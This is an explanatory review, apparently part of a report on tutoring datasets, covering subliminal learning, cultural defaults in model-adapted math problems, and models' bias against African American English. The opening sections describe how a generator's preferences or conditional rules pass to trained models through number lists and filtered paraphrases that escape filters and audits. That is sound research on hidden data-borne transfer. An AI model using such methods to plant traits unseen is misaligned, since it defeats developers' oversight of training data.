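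The claim about rank has not held up. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, noticed that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for every rank, although low ranks need a much larger one. When they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number lists from a generator told to love cats, the trained model named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time under full fine-tuning. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect at high ranks, so the number of different examples matters.

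Feng and colleagues also tried penalties that hold the weights close to their original values. These increased transfer, although developers might expect them to protect a model against side effects. They suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that accounts for the whole dataset, and that a model is more likely to make this change when it has less freedom to memorise individual examples. They report results for each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, so their figures show how large the effect can be under favourable conditions.

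Full fine-tuning can also transfer a trait from a small dataset. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred a trait using 10,000 number lists and plain gradient descent, the simplest rule for adjusting weights, but this also damaged the models' general ability to predict text. They saw no transfer at any of eight learning rates with AdamW, which is commonly used for language models. Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA, but LoRA makes it much more likely with modest amounts of data.

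### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested how much the two models need to have in common. They used versions of Pythia, a family of small open models, some with different starting weights and others trained on the same pretraining text in a different order. They also used versions of OLMo, another open family, that differ in starting weights and in the text they learned from. Each trained model had a control trained on numbers from a generator without the preference.

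They counted a run only if the trained model gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The gains below are percentage-point differences from the matching control.

| Generator and trained model | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
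| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, contrary to what the first experiments suggested. But the median of 0.8 points describes only the 19% of runs that beat every control, so a typical run with unrelated Pythia models showed even less. A few of these runs showed much larger gains, up to 61.1 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the models' language ability.

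The gap between related and unrelated models narrowed when the trained model learned from the generator's probabilities for every possible next word, not just from the words it produced. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Part of this signal was fairly explicit, because training included the generator's probability for "bear" even though the word never appeared in the text. Transfer dropped sharply when Tang and colleagues excluded animal names. The table describes the weaker signal present when a developer has only the text of generated lessons, without the probabilities.

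### What in the text carries the trait

To find out what information the numbers carry, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the generator's 10,000 replies. They then took lists from the original model, which had no special preference, and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. The new lists kept the generator's number frequencies but lost any connection between one number and the next, or between the numbers and the prompt.

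Three versions of Pythia trained on these lists still acquired 40–92% of the preference that the real lists passed on, while OLMo acquired only 5–36%. In earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect. Evidently, number frequencies can transmit much of a trait in some models, but the order and context of the numbers matter more in others.

The equivalent in a tutoring dataset would be a slight excess of certain ordinary words across thousands of dialogues. A reviewer who reads one dialogue at a time can't see this pattern, because no single dialogue contains it. Finding and correcting one odd statistic wouldn't be enough either. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) almost eliminated an easily read difference between the numbers produced by two generators, one that preferred ravens and one that preferred snails, but transfer did not detectably fall.

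Gisler and colleagues tested text closer to the prose of a lesson. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software. A second model rejected any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. Another copy of GPT-4.1 nano then trained on 10,000 of the accepted paraphrases. Its preference for the animal rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, compared with training on paraphrases from a model without the prompt. The rises for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

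The generator that favored dolphins then paraphrased insults about dolphins. Training on these paraphrases still raised the model's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points, though no human checked them for small shifts in meaning. If social biases behave the same way, adding dialogues that contradict a stereotype might not cancel a bias carried by the generator's wording. Nobody has tested this.

Such shifts may explain part of what looks like hidden transfer. In a variant called phantom transfer, the generator answers ordinary questions while prompted to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to it. The preference can still pass to another model, even one from a different family. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) compared the general meaning of the filtered answers with that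 of clean answers and used the difference to guess the topic of the bias. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their guesses scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't, which shows that some of the meaning had survived the filter.

Meaning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both the generator and the trained model, and transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. Random noise has no meaning that a filter could have missed. Transfer through prose probably occurs both through traces of meaning that many models can pick up and through statistical patterns that mainly affect models closely related to the generator.

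### Neighbouring traits and conditional behaviour

A trained model doesn't necessarily acquire the exact trait of its generator. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave generators a preference for one of 30 colours, animals or cities and measured the effect on all 30. For a generator with trait *z* and a possible answer *z′*, the gain is

gain(*z* → *z′*) = average of log [*p*_after(*z′*) / *p*_before(*z′*)]

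where *p* is the probability that the model gives the answer before or after training, and the average is over ten questions. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the generator's own trait. Training on numbers from a generator that preferred emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". The gains clustered among similar traits, and for cities the groups were geographic regions.

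An audit that checks only for the bias a developer knows about could therefore miss a related one. For example, training on text from a generator with a strong preference for one city might give a model a broader preference for that city's region. The finding concerns implanted preferences, though, and doesn't show that stereotypes about the people who live there would also transfer.

Generated text may make a model more likely to bring up a subject without passing on an attitude towards it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared generators told to love, hate or just think about a trait. Models trained on numbers from the generator told to love crimson named it as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for models trained on numbers from the generator told to hate it. But the numbers from the second generator also raised the probability that models gave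 to crimson, and all three prompts shifted the models' internal representation of unrelated images towards the trait by similar amounts. For a social group, the equivalent might be that the model becomes more likely to mention the group, with no change in how favourably it describes it.

A tutor that treats some learners differently from others is following a conditional rule. Dubiński and colleagues showed that one model can pass such a rule to others through lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a generator to answer in French when a prompt included a female name and in English otherwise. The models they trained on its number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names. The rule also applied to female names that the generator had never seen in training.

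The training that produced this result used the generator's probabilities and kept only the half of its answers most characteristic of it. When Dubiński and colleagues used the written numbers alone, they needed 4.5 million lists, and the rate of French peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. They call their experiments an existence proof and do not claim that the same thing happens in commercial training.

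### Relevance to tutoring data

No published study appears to have tested subliminal learning with a social bias that the generator picked up in pretraining. The closest is *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, whose researchers deliberately put the stereotypes into the generator. Cloud and colleagues consider the traits they tested simplistic, according to a notice from Nature Asia.

Extrapolating from the owl experiments to pretraining bias is risky. An owl prompt has a strong, consistent influence on every line the generator writes. A tendency to default to American classrooms, or to set lower expectations for some learners, is spread over many weak associations and may hardly affect how the generator words a multiplication hint.

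Text that mentions no group transfers bias most strongly when the generator and the trained model come from the same original model, but then the trained model already has whatever bias the original learned in pretraining. An unrelated generator may have biases that are new to the trained model, but their transfer through such text is much weaker.

Dubiński and colleagues raise the possibility that subliminal learning strengthens behaviour a model already has. They fine-tuned a generator to count letters, and a model trained on its filtered answers to unrelated questions improved at counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. But the generator was far better at counting than the original model, so the experiment is not evidence that a bias grows when both models have it to the same degree.

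This kind of transfer seems most plausible when a developer changes the generator before using it. For example, a developer might use a system prompt to make the generator play a strict British schoolmaster. This gives the generator a trait much as the owl prompt does, and the developer may well leave the prompt out of the training data. If the tutor starts from the same original model, it could pick up attitudes associated with the character, even from dialogues that contain only arithmetic. The same could happen if the developer had fine-tuned the generator on biased text.

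The experiments on written text trained a model to reproduce what the generator wrote, so they give little reason to expect hidden transfer from MathDial or ConvoLearn, where people wrote the text the tutor learns to reproduce. Hidden transfer is more likely from SocraTeach, because a model generated its tutor turns. But a tutor built on an open model unrelated to that generator would probably still inherit more from the dialogues' visible content than from any hidden pattern.

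## Cultural defaults in problems, examples and teaching style

In a mathematics dialogue, a problem about Emily buying cupcakes for a bake sale and one about Amina's chapatis can require the same multiplication but assume different knowledge. *Word problems*, a review of what makes such problems difficult, points out that solvers usually have to turn the story into an arithmetic problem before they can calculate. A child who has never heard of a bake sale may get stuck at that stage, wondering why anyone would buy cupcakes for a sale.

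### What an unfamiliar setting can cost a learner

Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, give two reasons to expect unfamiliar settings to harm learners. First, learners build a mental picture of the situation in a problem, and any effort they spend working out the setting leaves less working memory for the mathematics. Second, learners who never recognise the settings may conclude that the author was writing for someone else, and lose motivation.

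Suchdev and Lovato cite a 2026 study by Ntumi and colleagues that provides some direct evidence that unfamiliar settings increase the mental effort a problem takes, while familiar ones make problems clearer and more engaging. The study was a quasi-experiment with 160 pupils in Ghana. One group worked on problems with familiar settings and another on problems with unfamiliar ones, so existing differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

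The evidence on belonging is less direct. The research that Suchdev and Lovato cite concerns race and social fit in academic life, and women's place in mathematics, so applying it to the names and foods in word problems is an extrapolation. *The Role of Situational Interest in Personalized Learning* gives some indirect support. High-school students whose mathematics problems matched their interests became more interested in the work and did better in classroom exams. But replacing Emily with Amina relies on a guess about the learner's group rather than knowledge of the individual's interests, and may not help in the same way.

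### How models adapt word problems

Suchdev and Lovato tested how models make this kind of replacement. They chose 60 culturally rich English problems from GSM8K, which also supplied MathDial's problems, and asked three models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to translate each problem and adapt it to the learners' culture. The seven target languages were Hindi, Punjabi and Bengali for pupils in India, Sindhi and Urdu for pupils in Pakistan, and Sicilian and Italian for pupils in Italy. The prompt told the model to act as a primary school teacher in a named country but did not specify which details to change.

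The 60 problems contain 309 details that a translator might adapt, such as people, foods, shops and currencies. Across seven languages and three models, that makes 6,489 cases. Suchdev and Lovato coded each detail as preserved, localised (replaced with a local equivalent), generalised, changed to another type of thing, or missing. In one Sicilian problem, for example, Claude turned Sharon into Carmela and dollars into euros, but kept the tooth fairy.

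All three models made the same type of change in 62.5% of cases, but they agreed on the specific result in only 33.5%. For example, all three might localise "Sarah" for Italian pupils, but one might choose Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara. Claude localised the most and GPT-4.1 preserved the most. Suchdev and Lovato conclude that choosing a model is a cultural decision. That may be too strong, because they collected only one version of each problem from each model, at a setting that adds some randomness. Two runs of the same model would also have differed, and they did not measure by how much.

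### Measuring diversity with entropy

Disagreement between models would be harmless, and even welcome, if each model drew on a wide range of local details. To find out whether they did, Suchdev and Lovato used Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied a collection is. If the different values in a collection (names, for instance) have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = − Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

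Entropy is zero when every problem uses the same name. It rises as the number of names grows and as their shares become more equal.

Suppose eight English problems use eight different names. Each name has a share of 1/8, and H = 3 bits. A model then adapts the problems for India, using Priya four times, Rohan twice, and Aarav and Meera once each. The new entropy is

H = (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 1.75 bits

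The adaptation lowers H by 1.25 bits. The number of equally common names that would be just as varied, 2^H, falls from 8 to about 3.4. Each of the eight adapted problems could still look fine by itself.

Suchdev and Lovato translated the adapted details back into English and compared their entropy with that of the original English details across 26 categories. Average entropy fell in all 21 combinations of language and model, by between 0.062 bits (Sicilian with Gemini) and 0.296 bits (Hindi with Gemini). In 19 of the 21, the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely below zero. Correcting for small samples made the average fall slightly larger.

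Personal names lost by far the most diversity, 2.64 bits, which cuts the effective number of names to about a sixth. This drop accounts for roughly half of the average fall across all categories. Many other categories hardly changed, so the main finding is that models reuse a short list of local names.

A fall in entropy isn't always a fault. Entropy for currency details fell by about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi, but it should fall if every price in a Pakistani problem ought to be in rupees. The study also lacks a human comparison, and a teacher who adapted 60 problems in an afternoon might reuse a few favourite names too. However, a generator can repeat the same short list across tens of thousands of training dialogues, well beyond the one classroom a teacher reaches.

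### Surface changes and regional errors

The models mostly changed what the educator Zaretta Hammond calls surface culture, such as names, food and dress, rather than deep culture, such as norms and values. They localised 95.7% of personal names and 86.5% of food items. But they never changed "third-graders", although the equivalent is *terza elementare* in Italy, Class 3 in Pakistan and Standard 3 in India.

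Some replacements made no cultural sense. In Urdu and Sindhi, models turned an Easter egg hunt into an egg-hunting competition for Eid, a Muslim festival with no such tradition.

The Bengali problems show a more systematic error. Bengali speakers live in both India and Bangladesh. The prompt specified a teacher in India, but the models used the taka, Bangladesh's currency, in 77 of 101 cases. In Hindi, they used Indian rupees every time. One Bengali adaptation replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. Naming the country in a prompt is not enough to override what a model associates with the language.

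A currency such as the taka is easy to recognise, but spotting other errors requires knowledge of the language, and neither of the study's two annotators knew Bengali, Italian or Sicilian. The main annotator is a native speaker of Urdu and Sindhi who knows some Hindi and Punjabi. The second, a native speaker of Hindi who knows some Punjabi and Urdu, coded a 15% sample as a check. They relied on machine translation back into English and asked colleagues about ambiguous cases. Their agreement was highest for Bengali (0.909 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which suggests that the coding scheme is easy to apply consistently to back-translations, but doesn't show that the translations were right. The labels record only what changed and not whether the change was appropriate, so the study has no overall error rate.

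### Solving problems set in other cultures

Cultural defaults could also affect whether a tutor gets the answer right, and a tutor that miscalculates may mark a learner's correct answer wrong. Several teams have tested the effect on accuracy by rewriting GSM8K problems while keeping the numbers the same.

In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) kept 1,198 problems in English but replaced names, foods, places and other details with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname. They tested 14 models and counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right in all three attempts. Accuracy fell by as little as 0.3 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and as much as 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Claude and for Mistral Saba, a model trained on Middle Eastern and South Asian material, most differences were not statistically significant.

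Few of the errors were openly cultural. Of 18,887 wrong answers, 4.0% involved units or currency and 4.5% involved a misunderstood relationship. Most were ordinary mistakes in reasoning or calculation. The count includes errors on the original American problems, so it does not show which mistakes the new settings caused.

Some of the rewritten problems would be odd in any culture. In one, two people sell "64 Sai bhaji" instead of 64 chocolate bars, but Sai bhaji is a spinach and lentil dish that nobody counts in units. Karim and colleagues also report that models often miscalculated after "wife" was replaced with *jija*, which they attribute to unfamiliarity with non-Western families. But a *jija* is a sister's husband, so the replacement changed the relationship as well as the culture.

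Memorisation is another possible explanation, because GSM8K is public and models may have seen its problems during training. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting such contamination, discusses GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems similar in difficulty to GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, while leading models showed little or no gap. A 5.9-point drop on a culturally rewritten set is therefore no larger than the drop some models show on problems that are merely new. A useful control would replace American names and foods with different American ones.

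*Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models on American math problems and on versions adapted for India, China, Japan, Korea and a group of African countries. Most models did best on the American original. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest average drop, 13 points on the African version, but most of that came from one of the five prompts, where accuracy fell from 77.0% to 33.2%. The average drop with the other four was about 5 points. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better on the African, Chinese and Japanese versions than on the American one.

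In one problem from the same study, Jim watches television for 2 hours and reads for half as long, three times a week. How many hours does he spend on both in four weeks? Mixtral correctly answered 36. Replacing Jim with Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken was enough to make it leave out the multiplication by three every time, although the setting was no harder to understand.

Unfamiliar details do not always lower accuracy. *Bridging the Culture Gap* (Azime, Belay and colleagues, 2025) puts local names, organisations and currencies into problems in 18 languages, most of them African. Nearly all the models did better on plain translations that kept the English details than on these localised versions. But when the problems stayed in English and only the details changed, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B did better with the local details. After fine-tuning on localised problems, Gemma 2 9B did better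 on the localised test than on the translated one in 15 of 17 languages, compared with 5 after training on translations alone. Most of these differences were under 2 points on a test of 250 problems per language.

### Reasoning and newer models

Tomar and colleagues conclude that models with reasoning capabilities are more resilient to cultural change, but they did not test any models built specifically for reasoning. They compared prompts that asked for step-by-step working with prompts that did not, and the results were mixed. For Llama 3.1 8B with no worked example, asking for steps reduced the gap between the American and Japanese versions from 25.3 points to 9.8. For Llama 3.1 70B with one worked example, it widened the gap between the American and Korean versions from 1.4 points to 6.5. Azime and colleagues tested a model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and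 it showed some of the clearest effects of localisation in French and Swahili.

A model's size and general ability seem to matter more. In *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems*, Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues (2026) had translators put 250 problems into standard Arabic and five dialects, then made a second version with local names, places, currencies and, except in Moroccan Arabic, local numerals. The table gives average accuracy across the six varieties for five of the 11 models they tested.

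| Model | Translated only | Translated and localised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| Jais 2 8B | 65.7% | 60.7% |
| Atlas-Chat 2B | 25.1% | 19.9% |

By 2026, the accuracy gap on school arithmetic had almost disappeared for the strongest models in this test. It persisted in small models, including some built for Arabic, and developers may well choose a small model for an inexpensive tutor. Averages also hide changes in individual answers. Gemma 4 26B went from right to wrong or wrong to right on 5.6% of the problems that contained something to localise. Some of these changes are due to chance, but in 13 of 18 comparisons across the Gemma models, localising the problems changed more answers than rerunning the same problems.

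Writing a believable problem about life in Cairo takes more knowledge of the city than solving one does, so a model that solves such problems well may still lack the knowledge to write them. *x1* (2026) compared two small reasoning models. The one based on Qwen scored 19.7 points higher than the one based on Llama on multilingual mathematics, but more than 18 points lower on two tests of cultural reasoning.

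Recognising a correct cultural answer is also easier than producing one. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS 120B correctly answered 89.9% of multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture in Nigeria. Human evaluators judged only 3.4% of its written answers to 59 questions fully correct. A model that generates tutoring dialogues has to write, so a good multiple-choice score is weak evidence that it is suitable.

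Newer models still know some cultures much better than others. *CultureForest* (2026) tested reasoning about social norms and found that GPT-5.2's scores had a gap between cultures of 15 points on easy questions and 83 points on hard ones. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 79.4% of riddles from many communities and GPT-5.5 solved 76.3%, but even the strongest models struggled with riddles from the hardest communities. Extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 6.3 points, which is better evidence than the GSM8K studies provide that reasoning helps with cultural material. Web search lowered GPT-5.5's score by 11.8 points, perhaps because it returned familiar associations with a riddle's keywords.

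### Questioning, praise and directness

Teaching style can also be a cultural default. When a learner gives a wrong answer, a tutor can ask how the learner got it, say it is wrong, or demonstrate the method. Tutors can praise every attempt or only correct work. Learners' expectations of tutors come partly from their schools, so a blunt correction might seem helpful to one child and rude to another.

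*How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares human and simulated tutoring on the same mathematics problems. The human tutoring consisted of 49 online dialogues between fifth-grade pupils in Yunnan, in south-west China, and university volunteers whom the project had trained in Socratic questioning. For the simulated dialogues, GPT-4o received each problem and a summary of the human tutor's approach. It then played the Teacher, Student and Dean roles that Liu and colleagues had devised for SocraTeach, so the results bear directly on how developers make training data.

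The researchers classified the moves that tutors and learners made in each dialogue. The table shows the six types of move that differed significantly, each as an average share of all classified moves in a dialogue.

| Move | Simulated | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tutor asks a question | 30.2% | 33.9% |
| Tutor explains | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Tutor comments on performance, as in "Good job" | 7.5% | 13.6% |
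| Learner gives a minimal reply, as in "okay" | 22.3% | 14.7% |
| Learner gives a factual answer | 8.3% | 17.8% |
| Learner does not answer | 2.4% | 0.8% |

In a second analysis, Li, Jiang and colleagues examined which moves tended to occur together. Questions tended to occur with factual answers in human dialogues, and explanations with minimal replies in simulated ones. The researchers describe the simulated lessons as revolving around the latter pattern, but their counts suggest a milder conclusion, since the simulated tutor still asked almost four questions for every explanation. The two sets of transcripts were also processed differently. A GPT model tidied the human transcripts and people classified them by hand, while a smaller model classified the simulated ones before people checked its work.

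These results show that GPT-4o imitated the human tutors poorly, but they do not establish cultural bias. All the human tutors came from one country, and their questioning reflects their training in the Socratic method at least as much as any Chinese tradition. Despite instructions to teach the same way, GPT-4o partly reverted to explaining, a general tendency that Sharma and colleagues tried to counter with ConvoLearn. The simulated tutor also commented on performance about half as often as the volunteers did, so the figures on praise do not suggest an imported habit of constant encouragement.

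Testing for cultural bias would require comparing lessons by human tutors from several cultures with simulated lessons set in those cultures. If the simulated lessons always resembled, say, American tutoring more than local tutoring, that would be a cultural default. Poor imitation could still have a cultural effect, because if a generator uses the same style in every setting, an AI tutor trained on its dialogues may use that style in every classroom.

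Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *Investigating Bias*, compared written explanations, rather than dialogues, across languages. Three models explained 628 exercises based on the German curriculum in English, German and Arabic, and a panel of other models ranked the explanations. The panel ranked GPT-4o-mini's English version first for 493 exercises and its Arabic version first for 38. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the counts were much closer, at 233 and 206. The panel's comments often praised the Arabic explanations for warmth and accessibility. They praised the German ones for structure and terminology, but criticised some for assuming prior knowledge.

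The panel may have had its own cultural default. Mahran and Simbeck suggest that it could have mistaken short, direct Arabic explanations for incomplete ones, and no Arabic-speaking teachers ranked the same texts. This matters for training data because some developers use a model to check their generated dialogues, as Shi and colleagues did for 150,000 of them. If that model treats directness as a lack of detail, it could remove a legitimate teaching style from the tutor's training data.

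## Standard English and other varieties in tutoring dialogue

If a developer's prompt doesn't specify a variety of English, the model usually writes in Standard American English or something close to it. For learners who write differently, it matters which variety the tutor uses, whether it understands theirs, and whether it treats theirs as incorrect. A tutor that does well on one of these can still do badly on another.

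Suppose a tutor asks how many pupils are left over when 24 pupils form teams of 6. The learner writes, "It ain't nobody left over, cause 6 go into 24 four times." In African American English, speakers can use *it* where Standard English uses *there*, and two negatives can express a single negation, a pattern that linguists call negative concord. The learner means that nobody is left over, and both the answer and the reason are correct.

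A reply that addresses the mathematics might be, "Yes, nobody is left over. What would happen if 3 more pupils joined?" This tutor writes in Standard English but understands the learner and doesn't correct the grammar. A reply that corrects the grammar might be, "We say 'There isn't anybody left over.' Two negatives make a positive." This learner gets no feedback on the division, which was correct, and may conclude that the answer was wrong. A third tutor might take the two negatives literally, decide that the learner thinks somebody is left over, and explain division again. Even a tutor that never comments on grammar can misunderstand a learner in this way.

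In a language lesson, correcting the sentence may be the purpose of the lesson. Even then, "two negatives make a positive" misdescribes the learner's own variety, and a better correction would explain how formal written English expresses the same idea. A dataset therefore can't follow one rule for all subjects. If it mixes English and mathematics lessons, a tutor trained on it could learn to correct grammar in both.

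### The preference for Standard English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audited six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers started with tweets that an earlier project had attributed to African American users based on their locations and networks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English and then back into African American English. This produced 17,479 triplets of original, translation and back-translation. Three native speakers of African American English checked a sample of 2,000.

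For the continuation test, the researchers split each tweet and its translation into a beginning and an ending. They showed a model one beginning and two endings, one in each variety, and asked which ending was the better continuation. For example, the beginning "But I ain't doing no dishes" came with the endings "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". A model that adapted to the writer would choose the ending in the same variety as the beginning.

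Even after a beginning in African American English, most of the models usually chose the Standard English ending. Microsoft's Phi-4 chose it 59.9% of the time. By contrast, Google's Gemma 3 chose the African American English ending 63.4% of the time, and a DeepSeek model chose each ending about half the time regardless of the beginning. The Gemma result may not be reliable, because the model chose the African American English ending only 42.9% of the time on 2,000 pairs that the researchers held back for a later experiment.

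The researchers also compared the probabilities that the models gave to each ending, without asking them to choose. All six gave higher probabilities to the Standard English endings after either kind of beginning. But Gemini had written those endings and people had written the others, so part of the gap could come from the Standard English endings being tidy and machine-written. The back-translated tweets, which Gemini also wrote, would have made a fairer comparison.

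To find out which features trigger the preference, the researchers combined these probabilities into one score. If *x* is a beginning, *y* an ending, and the subscripts S and A stand for Standard and African American English, the score is the average of

log P(y_S | x_S) + log P(y_S | x_A) − log P(y_A | x_S) − log P(y_A | x_A)

A positive score means that the model favours Standard English endings overall. In all six models, the score was highest for tweets with syntactic features, especially negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Markers before the verb, such as *done* in "she done finished", came next. Forms such as "we was" and "he be working" had weaker effects. The researchers grouped whole tweets by the features they contained rather than changing one feature at a time, so other differences between the tweets may have contributed.

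They then tried to reduce the preference by activation steering, which alters a model's internal state while it runs and leaves its weights alone. For 7,000 pairs, they recorded the state at the end of each beginning and averaged the difference between the two varieties. This gave a direction *v* for each layer of the network. At the four layers that seemed to matter most, they changed the state *h* to

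*h*′ = *h* + β*w* *v*

where β sets the overall strength and *w* gives more weight to the more influential layers. The table shows how often each model chose the African American English ending after a beginning in the same variety, with no intervention, after LoRA fine-tuning on matching pairs, and with steering.

| Model | No intervention | LoRA | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
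| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering added 18 to 24 percentage points, about twice as much as LoRA. Accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. The steered models still chose the Standard English ending in a third to a half of cases.

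The continuation test measures which variety a model favours as the next piece of text, although the paper's title refers to correction. The first tutor in the example, which answered in Standard English and praised the division, would fail this test without correcting anyone. Another part of the audit comes closer to measuring unequal treatment. The models labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Among tweets that received the same label in their original and back-translated forms, between 13% (Gemma 3) and 48% (Llama 3.1 70B) received a different label in Standard English. A tutor that judges a learner's frustration from their wording could make the same kind of mistake.

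### How well models understand other varieties

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had a language model rewrite exam and logic questions in African American English, using 11 documented grammatical features. They then tested seven models on both versions. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.5% on science and mathematics and from 85.3% to 71.1% on social science. Across the seven models, accuracy fell by 3.8 to 9.2 percentage points on science and mathematics and by 0.7 to 6.7 on logic puzzles.

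Some of this loss may come from the rewriting. When Zhou and colleagues converted the questions back to Standard English, 93.7% kept their meaning. If the rest changed meaning when they were rewritten in African American English, a model could get them wrong even if it had no difficulty with the variety.

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used fixed grammatical rules for the rewriting and found smaller gaps. On MMLU, one of the sources Zhou and colleagues had used, GPT-4o-mini's score fell by 2.3 points on African American English, 2.7 on Indian English and 2.8 on Singaporean English. Rule-based rewriting may understate the gap, since Pan and colleagues cite other work in which text by human writers of African American English caused larger drops.

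Their headline figure, a reduction of up to 20%, needs careful interpretation because it counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in Standard English, so the score starts at 100% and can only fall. By this measure, the small model Gemma 2B lost 15.6 points on MMLU when the questions were in African American English, but its overall accuracy went from 34.1% to 34.2%. A model that guesses many of its answers will change many of them after any rewording.

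For a developer, the most useful finding is that three individual rules had large effects: *it* in place of *there*, a missing *is* or *are* before a noun, and *y'all*. Each accounted for at least 45% of the total loss on the questions to which it applied. Training on good replies to a few such constructions might therefore reduce much of the loss, and because several varieties share these constructions, the benefit could extend beyond African American English. Pan and colleagues propose this kind of training but did not test it.

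Zhou and colleagues also compared the explanations that models gave with their answers. They used the Flesch reading-ease score, which is higher for text with short sentences and short words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

GPT-4's explanations averaged 40.5 for questions in Standard English and 48.5 for the same questions in African American English. The other six models' averages were also higher for African American English, by 4.6 to 11.2 points. Explanations for African American English also contained more pronouns and positive words and less language expressing certainty.

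Nothing in the two versions of a question suggests that one writer knows less than the other, so the model is adjusting its explanation to the language variety rather than to the learner. The simpler explanation may still be the better one for a child. A prompt that combined a teacher's role, cultural context, recognition of the dialect and attention to readability cut GPT-4's accuracy gap from 10.7 points to 4.8 and its readability gap from 8.0 to 2.5. All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the gaps may well be smaller in current ones.

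### Reward models

The preference for Standard English comes partly from pretraining text. Later training can strengthen it through a reward model, which scores responses to prompts. Developers train the reward model on pairs of responses in which annotators, or sometimes a rule, have marked one as better, until it usually gives that one the higher score. They then train the language model to write responses that get high scores.

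*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, including some language models whose probabilities imply a score. The study used rule-based programs to rewrite 1,843 prompts, along with a better and a worse response to each, in African American English. After the rewriting, the models picked the better response 4 percentage points less often on average. All 17 did worse, 12 of them by a statistically significant margin.

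Mire and colleagues then kept the prompt in African American English and compared two versions of the same response. All 17 models gave the Standard English version a higher score. Training on such scores would push a tutor towards Standard English even when the learner writes in another variety.

The result is weaker for text that people wrote. On 2,365 human-written pairs, six reward models scored Standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. The models may have scored the rule-based text lower because it was awkward, since speakers had rated one program's output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. However, the human-written texts were mostly social media posts, which Mire and colleagues had to score without a prompt, so they resemble a tutor's replies less than the rewritten texts do.

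Neither test shows whether a reward model scores a tutor's reply higher when it corrects dialect. A developer could check this directly by collecting thousands of learner turns like the one in the team problem and scoring two replies to each, one about the mathematics and one about the grammar.

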